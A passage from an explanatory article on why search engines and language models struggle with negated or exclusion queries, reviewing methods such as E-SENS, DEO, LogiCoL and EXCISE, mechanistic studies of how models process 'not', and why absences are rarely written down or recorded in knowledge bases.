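The theorem concerns a retriever that can return every possible set of k documents, but nobody would ask for most of those sets. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem cannot be used to predict which kinds of combination will fail. A shop needs to return sets such as "shirts that are not striped", which are defined by features its embeddings may already represent.

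Even the failures on LIMIT don't all come from embedding size. In a small version with 46 people, each query had two correct answers, and the best embedding model found fewer than 60% of them in its first two results. Embeddings adjusted directly for the task solved it with 12 numbers each, while the models' embeddings had at least 1,024. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 descriptions, answered all 1,000 queries correctly. BM25 also did well until the researchers replaced the things people liked in the descriptions with synonyms, which cut its score by 89%.

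Studies disagree about how much training helps. Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar examples, and its recall@10 rose only from near zero to 2.8%. But *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work closed much of the gap on LIMIT by training for that task, and that embedding size alone does not explain the original results.

Agarwal and colleagues also prove a stronger result for a different kind of query, which combines several conditions that can each be met in several ways, as in "cotton or linen, and blue or green". For some collections of this type, the size of a single embedding must grow exponentially with the number of conditions, while a set of embeddings per text can stay much smaller. In their shopping test, late-interaction models still scored about twice as high as single-embedding models after both were trained for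 the task. The queries in that test combine "and" with "or", so the test doesn't measure exclusions.

Their proof covers negation, but it relies on information about absent features that real listings seldom provide. Each invented document has one embedding for every feature, positive if the feature is present and negative if it is absent. A query for "not striped" can then match the plain shirt's embedding for lacking stripes.

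### Subtracting the excluded thing

*E-SENS* applies the subtraction from the shirt example to real embedding models without retraining them. GPT-4o mini reads the query and extracts a short description of what the user wants to avoid. From "location of Friday Harbor Airport without bringing up Dayton International Airport", it extracts "Dayton International Airport". The system then scores each document d:

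S(d) = s(d, q) − β × s(d, q_excluded)

Here s is cosine similarity, q is the original query and q_excluded is the extracted description. The system rescales each set of similarities to between 0 and 1 before combining them, so the threshold of 0.41 from the shirt example does not apply.

Kim and colleagues averaged the results over the top 3, 5, 7 and 9. At β = 0.2, the violation rate fell by 0.19 to 0.22 across the four models, and recall fell by at most 0.004. This is a good trade, but a weak correction, because the excluded document was still in the top five for 51% to 69% of queries. These are the top-five results for text-embedding-3-large at higher values of β:

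| β | Correct document in top five | Excluded document in top five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.0% | 88.6% |
| 0.2 | 93.9% | 68.9% |
| 0.4 | 93.6% | 39.7% |
| 0.6 | 92.8% | 15.1% |
| 0.8 | 90.1% | 5.0% |
| 1.0 | 83.1% | 3.5% |

Setting β to about 0.6 removes most of the violations and lowers recall by roughly one point. Raising it from 0.8 to 1.0 lowers recall by another seven points and removes few of the violations that remain. Across the four models, average recall at β = 1 was 0.78 to 0.84, down from about 0.94.

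The researchers keep the original query in the formula because a rewritten query may lose useful context. Their figures suggest that the choice of query matters little if β is adjusted, because removing the unwanted words works much like a larger penalty. With text-embedding-3-large, the original query at β = 0.6 has a recall@5 of 92.8% and a violation rate of 15.1%, while the rewritten query at β = 0.3 has 92.6% and 14.4%.

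The best β also depends on the collection. Kim and colleagues tried the method on 323 questions containing "not" from BoolQuestions, a test of logical search. With text-embedding-3-small, β = 0.2 lowered the violation rate in the top five only from 99% to 98%. A β of 0.9 cut it to 23%, but recall fell from 97% to 81%. This may be partly because the collection had only 646 passages. With so few alternatives, an excluded passage can stay in the top five even after a large penalty.

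### Moving the query instead

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *DEO*, change the query embedding itself. GPT-4.1-nano splits the request into several positive queries, which describe what the user wants, and several negative ones, which describe what to avoid. The method starts from the original query embedding, e₀, and adjusts it in small steps to reduce this quantity:

L(e) = λₚ × (average squared distance from e to the positive queries) − λₙ × (average squared distance from e to the negative queries) + λ₀ × |e − e₀|²

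The first term pulls the embedding towards what the user wants, the second pushes it away from what they exclude, and the third keeps it near the original query. For text, the researchers set λₚ and λₙ to 1 and λ₀ to 0.2. Let p be the average of the positive embeddings and n the average of the negative ones. With those settings, some algebra shows that L is lowest at:

e = e₀ + 5(p − n)

The method therefore adds the wanted part of the request and subtracts the unwanted part. It stops after 20 steps, which may be well before the lowest point. Results got worse beyond 100 steps, so the full shift is probably too large.

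DEO is also closer to *E-SENS* than it first appears. For any query q, excluded description t and document d:

(q − βt) · d = q · d − β(t · d)

Subtracting t from the query has the same effect as subtracting each document's similarity to t from that document's score. The rescaling in *E-SENS* changes the size of the penalty but not this equivalence. A single query embedding can therefore express everything that *E-SENS* does, which is further evidence that exclusions don't inherently require more numbers.

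On NegConstraint, a collection of queries with negative conditions, DEO raised the nDCG@10 of BGE-large-en-v1.5 from 0.714 to 0.788. It also raised the recall@5 of OpenAI's CLIP from 0.479 to 0.539 on COCO-Neg, a set of image searches with negated descriptions. The adjustment took 0.016 seconds on an ordinary processor, not counting the call to the language model.

Lee and colleagues argue that most of the gain comes from adjusting the embedding rather than splitting the query. With BGE-M3, another embedding model, splitting alone raised nDCG@10 from 0.725 to only 0.731 or 0.742, depending on the version, while the full method reached 0.795. But the version that scored 0.731 averaged the positive and negative queries together, which puts the unwanted thing back into the search. A fairer test would have used the positive queries alone, since removing the exclusion worked so well for *E-SENS*.

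DEO also depends on splitting the request correctly. GPT-4.1-mini rated 92% of the splits on NegConstraint correct, but the split in the paper's main example has errors. The query is for information about Bayreuth as a cultural centre and photomontage as an art form, excluding examples of photomontage. All three positive queries are about Bayreuth, and none covers photomontage as an art form. The negative queries include biographical details of photomontage artists, which the user didn't exclude.

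### Subtracting word weights

Subtraction can also remove things the user wants. *Constructing Set-Compositional and Negated Representations for First-Stage Ranking* (Krasakis, Yates and Kanoulas, 2025) traces this problem to earlier work by Dominic Widdows on *orthogonal negation*, which removes from a query embedding only the part that points in the excluded direction. In the shirt example, it turns (1, 1) into (1, 0). The method removed unwanted concepts well but could still damage the search for wanted ones, because related concepts overlap.

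Krasakis and colleagues use SPLADE, which represents a text as a list of weights for words, including related words that the text doesn't contain. The separate words make the overlap visible. Their example is a search for birds of Colombia that do not live in Venezuela:

| Word | Birds of Colombia (A) | Birds of Venezuela (B) | Plain subtraction | Disentangled negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| birds | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
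| fly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Andes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Colombia | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Venezuela | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Plain subtraction removes birds from the query and leaves only Colombia. The researchers' *disentangled negation* avoids this by subtracting a word's weight only if the word is absent from the wanted part. Set-Comp LSR, which roughly doubled SPLADE's scores on A \ B queries in the comparisons above, uses this method. It needs no training, but something has to divide the query into A and B first. The researchers took the divisions from *QUEST*, although they report that language models could make them very accurately in early trials.

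The rule can also fail to penalise words that should count against a document. A word that describes both the wanted and the unwanted items keeps its full positive weight, however strongly it is associated with the unwanted ones.

In its standard form, SPLADE replaces every negative weight with zero, so training can teach it to leave out an excluded word but not to lower the score of documents that contain it. Krasakis and colleagues changed the model to allow negative weights and found large improvements where there was enough training data. Signed MaxSim makes a similar change to late-interaction models.

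### Training on related queries

LogiCoL, a method from Shen and colleagues, trains the encoder to place exclusion queries correctly, so the query doesn't have to be split at search time. Training presents related queries together, such as "orchids of Malaysia but not Thailand" and "orchids of Thailand". It applies two penalties besides the usual reward for ranking correct documents highly.

The exclusion penalty applies when two queries should have no results in common. For each query, the method converts the document scores into shares that add up to 1. It then measures how much the two sets of shares differ, using *symmetric KL divergence*, and penalises the model if the divergence is below 0.2. Suppose there are only two documents. If both queries give them shares of 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0 and the model receives the full penalty. If one query gives shares of 0.7 and 0.3 and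 the other gives 0.3 and 0.7, the divergence is about 0.34 and there is no penalty.

The subset penalty applies when every result for one query must also be a result for another. For example, any document that scores highly for "orchids of Malaysia and Thailand" should also score highly for "orchids of Malaysia".

After this training, the correlation between the scores for "A and B" and "A but not B" fell from 0.88 to 0.13. Recall@100 on the exclusion queries in QUEST+Variants rose for all four models in the study:

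| Model | Ordinary training | LogiCoL |
|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 14.7% | 17.1% |
| GTE-base | 18.0% | 21.5% |
| Contriever | 15.7% | 20.4% |
| E5-base-v2 | 18.9% | 21.5% |

Shen and colleagues also counted how often the excluded items had a better average rank than the correct ones. This rate fell by more than 20% for every model.

The two penalties account for only a small part of the improvement in recall. With E5-base-v2, recall@100 on the original *QUEST* was 39.9% when the model trained on the enlarged set of queries in random order. Mixing in groups of related queries raised it to 41.7%, and adding the penalties raised it to 42.1%. The main benefit seems to come from showing the model queries that use the same words but need different answers. Training only on these groups worked less well than mixing them with random queries, probably because the model also needs practice at telling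 topics apart.

The usual training objective rewards a model for placing a query near a matching text. *SetBERT* focuses instead on moving the query away from non-matching texts, because the possible matches for an exclusion are too varied to cover. Films about Vietnam that are not about war, for example, could be romances, comedies or dramas. GPT-3.5 wrote the 150,000 training examples, which pair queries containing "and", "or" or "not" with matching and non-matching sentences.

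This raised BERT-base's recall@100 on *QUEST* from 0.182 to 0.296, but BERT-large's only from 0.300 to 0.314, so a larger model seems to gain much less. These averages cover all *QUEST* templates, including those without exclusions. Triplet loss, a common objective that trains a model to place matching texts closer to the query than non-matching ones, made results worse. The researchers think it pushes the query too far from the excluded text, since "trees not found in the Amazon" has a lot in common with "trees found in the Amazon".

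Both methods used small models, and the LIMIT+ results gave no sign that LogiCoL's improvement carries over to other collections.

### Identifying the excluded topic without a language model

In *EXCISE*, Ali, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026) correct late-interaction models at search time. They call MaxSim's tendency to promote the excluded topic *exclusion inversion*. They found that no way of reading the existing embeddings recovers the exclusion, because the difficulty is working out from the query which topic the user wants to avoid.

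*EXCISE* therefore adds two small modules with 1.5 million parameters in total. They identify the excluded topic and compute new embeddings for the 100 shortlisted documents. A fixed rule then moves documents that match the excluded topic down the list. The stored index stays the same, so a service would not have to reprocess its whole collection.

The researchers tested the method with three late-interaction models on six collections. In all 18 combinations, it did better than both the original model and a fine-tuned version. On ExcluIR, "exclusion success@10" rose from 0.058 to 0.691. This measure probably requires the excluded document to stay out of the top ten as well as the correct document to appear there. If it required only the correct document, 0.058 would be much too low, since ColBERT ranked that document first for 57% of ExcluIR queries in 2024.

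If so, a rough comparison with *E-SENS* is possible. Before any correction, text-embedding-3-large had the correct document in its top nine for 95.1% of queries and the excluded one for 92.2%. The share of queries with only the correct document in the top nine must be between 2.9% and 7.8%, a range that includes the starting score for *EXCISE*. With the *E-SENS* penalty at β = 0.8, the two figures are 91.3% and 5.6%, so the share is at least 85.7%. That is higher than the 69.1% for *EXCISE*, but the base models are different, and β = 0.8 looks good partly because it can be chosen after seeing the test results. *E-SENS* also needs a call to GPT-4o mini for every query, while the modules in *EXCISE* are tiny.

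Ali and colleagues also released X-BENCH, a test with explicit, implicit and compound exclusions, and checks for whether a correction harms other searches. Over 1,860 queries, *EXCISE* outperformed every fine-tuned cross-encoder in the comparison. The cross-encoders all got worse on the checks for harm, while *EXCISE* matched the uncorrected model with the strongest of its three base models.

### When the right document mentions the excluded thing

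Penalties based on similarity have a common weakness: a correct document may mention what the user wants to avoid. Let x be an excluded document, c a correct one, q the query and t the excluded description. If x is more similar than c to the excluded description, the correct document ranks higher only when:

β > (s(x, q) − s(c, q)) / (s(x, t) − s(c, t))

The more the correct document c resembles the excluded description, the smaller the denominator and the larger β must be. If c resembles the description at least as much as x does, increasing β cannot move c above x.

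Kim and colleagues found this problem when they examined the cases where their penalty hurt the correct document. Some correct documents mentioned the excluded thing in passing, such as a film's page that listed an actor the user wanted to avoid. In other cases, the correct and excluded documents covered closely related subjects, such as two adaptations of the same work. The method scores each document as a whole, so it cannot distinguish a brief mention from the main subject.

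The problem is worse when the document mentions the feature to say that it is absent. Suppose the shop adds a listing that reads "shirt, no stripes". If the encoder gives "no" as little weight as it gives "without", the listing gets the same embedding as the striped shirt, (1, 1), and no value of β can separate the two shirts. Once β exceeds 0.41, the listing falls below a plain shirt whose description doesn't mention stripes. The same problem arises with word weights, because a bird's article that says "absent from Venezuela" contains the word that disentangled negation penalises.

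NevIR comes closest to testing this, since many of its pairs contain one passage that denies what the other states. DEO raised pairwise accuracy only from 25.5% to 27.8% for BGE-large-en-v1.5 and from 26.7% to 29.3% for BGE-M3, close to the 25% expected from random ranking. Weller and colleagues found that single-embedding models give the two passages in a NevIR pair nearly identical embeddings, so changing the query shifts both scores by almost the same amount and can do little to reorder them. To rank them correctly, a system needs document embeddings that reflect the negation, or a second stage that reads the passages.

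If someone searches a menu for "dishes without nuts", a penalty on "nuts" could lower the score of a dish labelled "contains no nuts" but barely change the score of leeks with romesco, because the menu doesn't mention the nuts in the sauce.

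## Why do language models name an excluded item when they register the word "not"?

A chatbot that answers from memory has no documents to rank, but naming the unwanted thing can still pull its answers towards that thing, much as it does with a retriever. Researchers first saw this in 2020, when Kassner and Schütze asked BERT and similar models to complete pairs of sentences such as "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___", and the models barely distinguished the two. Studies in 2022 and 2023 found that some models of this type did respond to "not" when given enough context. Other tests from 2023 found that newer, text-generating models still made many errors with negation.

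These studies looked only at the models' output. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also examined the computation inside the models. Its results suggest that a model can respond to "not" and still prefer the excluded answer, which may explain why the earlier findings seemed to conflict.

### Shifting the odds without changing the answer

The researchers wrote 162 questions, half by hand and half with GPT-4's help, on subjects such as animals, foods and operating systems. Four templates turned these into 648 pairs of prompts. One pair is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Each pair has two one-word answers, here "frog" and "dog", and a model is correct if it gives the right word a higher probability than the wrong one.

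They tested six open models with about 7 billion parameters each. All were base models, which have not yet had the training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Correct on positive prompts | Correct on negated prompts | Odds shift the right way | Negated prompts, late attention off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 |
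| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 |

The fourth column shows how often negation makes "dog" more likely relative to "frog", by any amount. Suppose a model gives "frog" a probability of 60% and "dog" 3% after the positive prompt, then 20% and 10% after the negated one. "Frog" goes from being 20 times as likely as "dog" to twice as likely. This counts as a shift in the right direction, even though "frog" is still more likely.

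Although the models scored near 50% on the negated prompts, about what guessing would produce, "not" did affect their choices. A model that ignored "not" would choose the same word for both prompts in a pair, so it would be right on the negated prompt only when it was wrong on the positive one, which for these models would be 4% to 8% of the time. Negation must therefore have changed the preferred word in at least two fifths of the pairs. In most of the others, it raised the odds of the correct word, but not enough to make it the preferred one.

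### Two processes inside the model

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates in a series of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). Each layer contains *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head gives every earlier token a weight and takes most of its information from the tokens with the highest weights. A *feed-forward network* then transforms each token's numbers separately. The model predicts the next word from the numbers at the last token. In the amphibian prompt, the last token is "a", which has no connection with animals, so attention heads must copy the relevant information from "animal", "not" and "amphibian".

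Zhou and colleagues found that in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, attention moves information about "not" to the word it negates, such as "amphibian" in "not an amphibian". By layer 4 of Llama, a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly from the activations at "amphibian" whether the prompt contained "not". Around layer 14, other attention heads carry a combined representation of "not an amphibian" to the last token. Feed-forward networks in later layers then raise the probability of words that fit that description.

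The researchers interpreted the heads' output by converting it into scores for every word in the model's vocabulary. The heads raised the score of "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean".

The heads also lower the scores of words related to the negated concept, Y, but the researchers found this less often. They used another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, to find related words among the ten that each layer's attention raised or lowered most. This turned up a raised word related to "not Y" for more than 80% of the prompts and a lowered word related to Y for more than 30%. The researchers conclude that building a representation of "not Y" matters more than suppressing Y. The comparison is biased towards that conclusion, because far more words fit "not in Europe" than "in Europe", and a prompt counted if there was one match in any of the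 nine layers.

The competing process is a shortcut in which some attention heads around layer 17 of Llama promote words associated with "amphibian", such as "frog", regardless of "not". The final preference depends on both processes, so the model can prefer "frog" even if it has represented the negation correctly.

### Switching off late attention

If this account is right, disabling the later heads should improve the answers to negated prompts. The researchers disabled them by letting them read only the first token, which just marks the start of the text, and the current token. On average, 64% to 80% of the last token's attention in these prompts already goes to those two tokens, so the change does not stop the model from working.

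Restricting attention in this way from a middle or late layer onwards raised accuracy on the negated prompts to between 64% and 69% (last column of the table) and left accuracy on the positive prompts almost the same. In Llama, the researchers also disabled attention in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when they did this around layer 14, rose around layer 17, and hardly changed in much later layers.

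These results are good evidence that the shortcut exists, but it does not explain most of the errors. Disabling late attention removed between 18% and 38% of each model's errors on negated prompts, even though the researchers chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts. About a third of the answers were still wrong. The results do not fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that late attention causes the poor accuracy.

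The bias towards the excluded answer seems to develop early in training. The researchers tested versions of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its pre-training, when it was learning to predict ordinary text. Its accuracy on negated prompts first dropped steeply, then partly recovered and levelled off. This may be because the model learns to associate amphibians with frogs before it learns how "not" changes the answer, especially as writers seldom list what a thing is not. The researchers tested only OLMo-2 in this way, so other models may develop differently.

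### Newer models that repeat their answers

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found a similar problem in models trained to follow instructions. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model answered the first question correctly, they checked whether it gave the same answer to the second. Their collection has 105,048 pairs, about half of them set aside for testing, and covers facts, fictional families and pictures.

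The eight models repeated their answers in 37% to 71% of these cases, with Gemma 3-27B-IT lowest and Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct highest. Two commercial models from 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, also did so in 40% and 52% of cases.

Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. One would expect the opposite from a person, since knowing that Madrid is the capital makes it easy to avoid saying Madrid. In Gemma 3-12B-IT, the researchers found that negation weakens the heads that retrieve the original answer and strengthens feed-forward units that promote a default alternative of the same kind. If that default is Paris, the model has an alternative to Madrid for the question about Spain but no alternative to Paris for the same question about France.

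Yoon and colleagues found the same changes when the model failed as when it succeeded, but weaker. One head's attention to words such as "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated the same answer. Zhou and colleagues emphasise a shortcut that overrides the negation, while Yoon and colleagues emphasise a correction that is too weak to begin with. A model could have both problems.

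Extra training helped. The researchers trained Gemma 3-12B-IT to shift its preferences further when it was more confident in the original answer. The share of changed answers rose from 58% to 97% on the question type used in training and from 47% to 85% on the other five types.

The repetition rates don't show how often models get real requests wrong, because hardly anyone would ask what is *not* the capital of Spain. A model might reasonably treat the "not" as a mistake and give the capital. The researchers used a model to filter out ungrammatical and ambiguous questions, but they told it not to reject questions for being unnatural. "Name a Spanish city other than the capital" would have been a fairer test of whether a model can exclude Madrid.

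### Does banning a word make it more likely?

People who try not to think of a white bear often think of it more. Several studies have looked for a similar effect in language models. An early one, *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024), tested chatbots that were told to avoid one topic and discuss a related one instead, for example to discuss British universities but not American ones. The test conversations were designed to lead towards the banned topic, and in some of them the user asked about it directly. GPT-4 judged whether the chatbot's final reply mentioned the banned topic, and its judgments closely matched those of two human annotators on a sample of 200 replies.

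| Model | Mentions the topic without a ban | Mentions it with a ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |
| OpenHermes-7B after extra training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B after extra training | 34% | 15% |

The ban had little or no effect on the two OpenHermes models, and the three-point rise for the smaller one is weak evidence that the ban backfired. It helped the other two models, especially GPT-4. The OpenHermes models came close to GPT-4's level after they were trained to prefer replies rewritten to leave out the banned topic. The judge was asked to count any mention, so the figures may include polite refusals such as "I can't discuss American universities".

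Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, report a much stronger effect. They built 5,000 prompts such as "Write about animals on a farm. Do not mention sheep", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They then measured the probability that each of nine open models would produce the banned word next. Their main measure is:

Δ = log₂ p(banned word) − average log₂ p(banned word) after the longest passages

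An increase of 1 means the word is twice as likely. When the added text was on the same subject, the average increase across lengths, counting decreases as zero, was 2.8 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 4.3 for Bloom-560M. Those figures correspond to probabilities about 7 and 19 times higher. For GPT-OSS-20B, the largest model in the study, the average increase was only 0.09.

This measure does not show that the ban backfired, because it compares a recent ban with one many sentences earlier rather than with a prompt that has no ban. Models tend to reuse recent words, so "sheep" would probably become less likely as the text went on even if the prompt had asked for sheep. The study included prompts without the ban, but its main figures do not use them as the baseline.

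The researchers also disabled the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time. About 27% of the heads made the banned word more likely, 30% made it less likely, and the rest had little effect. The heads that promoted the word most strongly were mostly in layers 12 to 17. This range includes the layer where Zhou and colleagues found the shortcut in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, but also the layer that helped with negation.

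A better comparison comes from Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, which measures the probability of the same word with and without a ban. Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with one natural answer, such as "The capital of France is", and told it not to use that answer. The more likely the word was without the ban, the more often the model used it anyway:

share of answers that break the ban ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76P₀))

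The model broke the ban in 5% of answers when the word's probability without the ban (P₀) was below 0.2 and in 44% when it was 0.8 or higher.

Naming the banned word made it more likely in about 16% of all prompts. The rate was 27% among prompts where the model's most probable answer broke the ban, and 13% among the others. Bans usually lower the word's probability, but sometimes by too little to keep the model from using it.

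Rana also found a different cause from Zhou and colleagues. In Qwen's last layers, attention worked against the banned word while the feed-forward networks promoted it, and the feed-forward effect was stronger in failures. The causes may differ because Rana's prompts contain the banned word, while a prompt like "an animal that is not an amphibian" in Zhou and colleagues' task doesn't mention frogs. A model may therefore use different processes to exclude a named item and to exclude everything with a certain feature.

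Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, found that a banned concept can be detected in Llama-3.1-8B's internal representations even when the output does not name it. They present this as a gap between what the model represents and what it writes. But a model needs some record of what to avoid, so the presence of the concept is not a fault in itself.

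### How much of this applies to lists?

None of these experiments counted excluded items in a list. One of the four templates used by Zhou and colleagues begins a list ("Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:"), but they compared the probabilities of only two first words. A model that prefers "frog" to "dog" might still have begun its list with "horse". The 50% accuracy they found therefore does not mean that half the items in a list would be wrong.

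The mechanism suggests that lists should be hardest when the request excludes the items a model would usually name first. Asking for birds that cannot fly rules out robins, sparrows and most other common answers, while asking for birds that do not live in Antarctica rules out almost none of them. If Rana's results extend to lists, the request for flightless birds should produce more violations, but this prediction still needs testing.

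The main uncertainty is how much it helps a model to reason before answering. Zhou and colleagues measured the very next word, so their models had no chance to write out a candidate and reject it. Mann and colleagues' study also gave models no such chance, so reasoning cannot explain the low figure for GPT-OSS-20B, although that model can reason before it answers. Mann and colleagues suggest that its training data or design may explain the result.

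In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on models that do reason. They gave six models rules such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true" and asked whether a given proposition followed. Each question specified one of four formal meanings of "not". Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly, and o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model from 2025, got 95% right. Three open models scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the meaning of "not". One of these, DeepSeek-R1 32B, also writes out its reasoning, so reasoning alone does not guarantee a good score.

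Claude Sonnet 5 took both this test and the one by Yoon and colleagues. It made no errors on the logic problems but repeated its answer to 40% of questions like the one about Spain. It can apply "not" when a problem defines the word and supplies every fact, so its repeated answers more likely come from how it reads an odd question, or from answering too quickly, than from a general inability to handle negation.

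A list query falls somewhere between these two tests. The request is usually clear, but the facts come from the model's memory. Step-by-step prompting did little to help GPT-4o-mini on the Freebase questions described earlier, but that is a small model from 2024. A stronger model might draft "penguin, kiwi, puffin" as birds that cannot fly, then check each name before answering. The check would remove the puffin only if the model's memory included the fact that puffins can fly.

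## Why is absence so rarely written down?

A model needs to know that puffins can fly to remove the puffin from its list of flightless birds, and most bird guides include that positive fact. But confirming that a dish has no nuts requires a negative fact, and there are far too many of those for anyone to write them all down.

Suppose a recipe site has 10,000 dishes and 200 possible ingredients, with 8 ingredients in each dish:

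facts of presence: 10,000 × 8 = 80,000

facts of absence: 10,000 × (200 − 8) = 1,920,000

Each dish lacks 24 listed ingredients for every one it contains. If the site adds yuzu to its list of ingredients and uses it in 20 dishes, it gains 20 facts about dishes that contain yuzu and 9,980 about dishes that don't. Because there is always another ingredient to add, Razniewski and colleagues call the set of true negative statements "quasi-infinite".

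A computer could store two million facts, but somebody would have to supply them. A cook who recorded every missing ingredient would add 192 lines to each recipe, and few readers would want them. Listing the eight ingredients used gives the same information, provided the reader knows the list is complete.

### What writers leave out

The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation follow a *maxim of quantity*, saying as much as the listener needs and no more. Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), used this idea to explain *reporting bias*, the mismatch between how common something is and how often people write about it. Their extraction program found almost a million statements that a person may have eyes, but fewer than 1,600 that a person may have a spleen. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" was nearly five times as common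 as "hugged", and "was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time".

People usually mention that something lacks a feature only when readers would expect it to have that feature. Nobody writes that a shirt has no wheels, but Gordon and Van Durme's example, "The tree had no branches", is worth writing because trees usually have them. They also suggest that people report unsurprising facts that matter to them and leave out unusual facts that are trivial. This could explain why a menu marks nut-free dishes but not leek-free ones.

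A seller has a reason to label a cola "sugar-free" because buyers expect sugar, but has little reason to write "no stripes" on the listing for a white shirt.

Photo captions make these omissions easier to study because a researcher can compare the text with the picture. Van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott (2016), in *Pragmatic factors in image description*, searched two large caption collections for words such as "no", "not" and "without". They found them in 0.56% of captions in Flickr30K and 0.54% in Microsoft COCO. In Flickr30K, 488 captions noted that something was absent, but 282 of the collection's negations were about people without shirts and 59 about people without shoes. That leaves roughly 150 statements of any other absence among about 160,000 captions. The search did not count words such as "shirtless", so the true figures are somewhat higher.

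One caption in Flickr30K, a collection of photos with five captions each, describes a woman at graduation without a cap, which is noteworthy only to someone who knows that graduates often wear one. Writers also disagree about what is worth mentioning. Of the photos with at least one caption containing a negation, 86% had only one such caption.

People can describe absences when asked to. For *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), Kamath, Hessel and colleagues collected captions for the same 100 photos under different instructions. Genuine negation appeared in 2% of the captions written under COCO's original instructions, which did not ask for it, and in 52% of those written under instructions that did. Because the photos were the same, this is good evidence that people leave absences out because they see no need to mention them, not because absences are hard to describe.

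### Many negations, few absences

Negation is common in English, which may seem to conflict with the claim that people seldom write down absences. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (2022) reports negation in 22.6% to 29.9% of sentences in general-purpose text. *Using Structured Representation and Data* (2019) cites an older estimate of 12.8% for written English and reports negation words in 26% of nearly 90,000 customer-service tweets.

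Most negations, however, don't describe a feature that a thing lacks. According to Razniewski and colleagues, those in newspapers and blogs are mostly about what people did not do or say. Encyclopedias contain few negations, and many of these are temporary or qualified, as in "Hawking was not initially successful academically". Even in captions, a negation word can be part of a slogan or an idiom. Kamath and colleagues found such words in 0.8% of the captions in LAION-2B, a huge collection of captioned web images, but they checked a sample by hand and estimated that only 0.1% of captions used negation to describe the picture.

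Even when many sentences contain a negation, most absences can go unstated. Suppose the recipe site publishes a million sentences, 100 for each dish, and a quarter of them contain a negation. If each of those 250,000 sentences stated a different absence, they would cover only 13% of the 1,920,000 absences. In practice, the share would be smaller, because many of the sentences would be instructions such as "do not overcook".

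### Negative statements in knowledge bases

A knowledge base could record absences that no writer would find interesting, but most record very few. ConceptNet, a collection of everyday knowledge, has negated versions of its six main relations, such as "not capable of", but less than 2% of its content is negative. Some of that content is of little use, like the statement that trees cannot walk.

Wikidata, a large public knowledge base, has a special "no value" marker. Its entry for Angela Merkel has this marker under "child", which means that she has no children. A blank would leave the question open. Razniewski and colleagues counted 20,600 such statements in 2023, across more than 100 million items. The marker works only when there is nothing to list. It could record that a dish has no ingredients, but not that none of its ingredients is a nut. A separate relation, "does not have part",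 is closer to what a query such as "birds without wings" needs, but Wikidata had only 535 statements of that kind.

Since nobody can record every absence, researchers have looked for ways to select the noteworthy ones. One method compares an entity with similar entities, or peers. For the physicist Stephen Hawking, it works like this:

1. Find peers, such as Max Planck and Albert Einstein.
2. Collect statements about the peers that the knowledge base does not make about Hawking, such as winning the Nobel Prize in Physics.
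3. Keep a candidate only if the knowledge base lists something else of the same kind for Hawking. It lists other awards, so the method assumes that his awards are complete. It lists no hobbies, so the method draws no conclusion about whether he read for pleasure.
4. Rank the remaining candidates by how many peers they apply to. Both peers won the Nobel Prize, but only Einstein was the father of Eduard Einstein, so the missing prize ranks higher.

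In a test with crowd workers, this method scored 81% for correctness and 44% for *salience*, or how interesting the statements were. A later version, which also uses information such as the order in which people won a prize, scored 91% and 54%. In another evaluation, simply treating everything missing as false scored 93% for correctness but less than 7% for salience, because it produces statements such as "Stephen Hawking's capital is not Paris".

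Other methods use text that reveals what people expected. When someone types "Why didn't Stephen Hawking win the Nobel Prize?" into a search engine, the question implies that he did not win. Similarly, if a Wikipedia editor changes the discoverer of uranium from Marie Curie to Martin Heinrich Klaproth, the old version is probably a common mistake, so it is worth recording that Curie did not discover uranium.

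These methods work better for summaries than for filtering search results. One of them produces the statement that gorillas, unlike lions and zebras, have no tail, which would help with a search for land mammals without tails. But a search for dishes without nuts needs an answer for every dish, including the many where nobody would expect nuts. A method that favours surprising absences will tend to leave those dishes out, as human writers do.

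### What a blank field can mean

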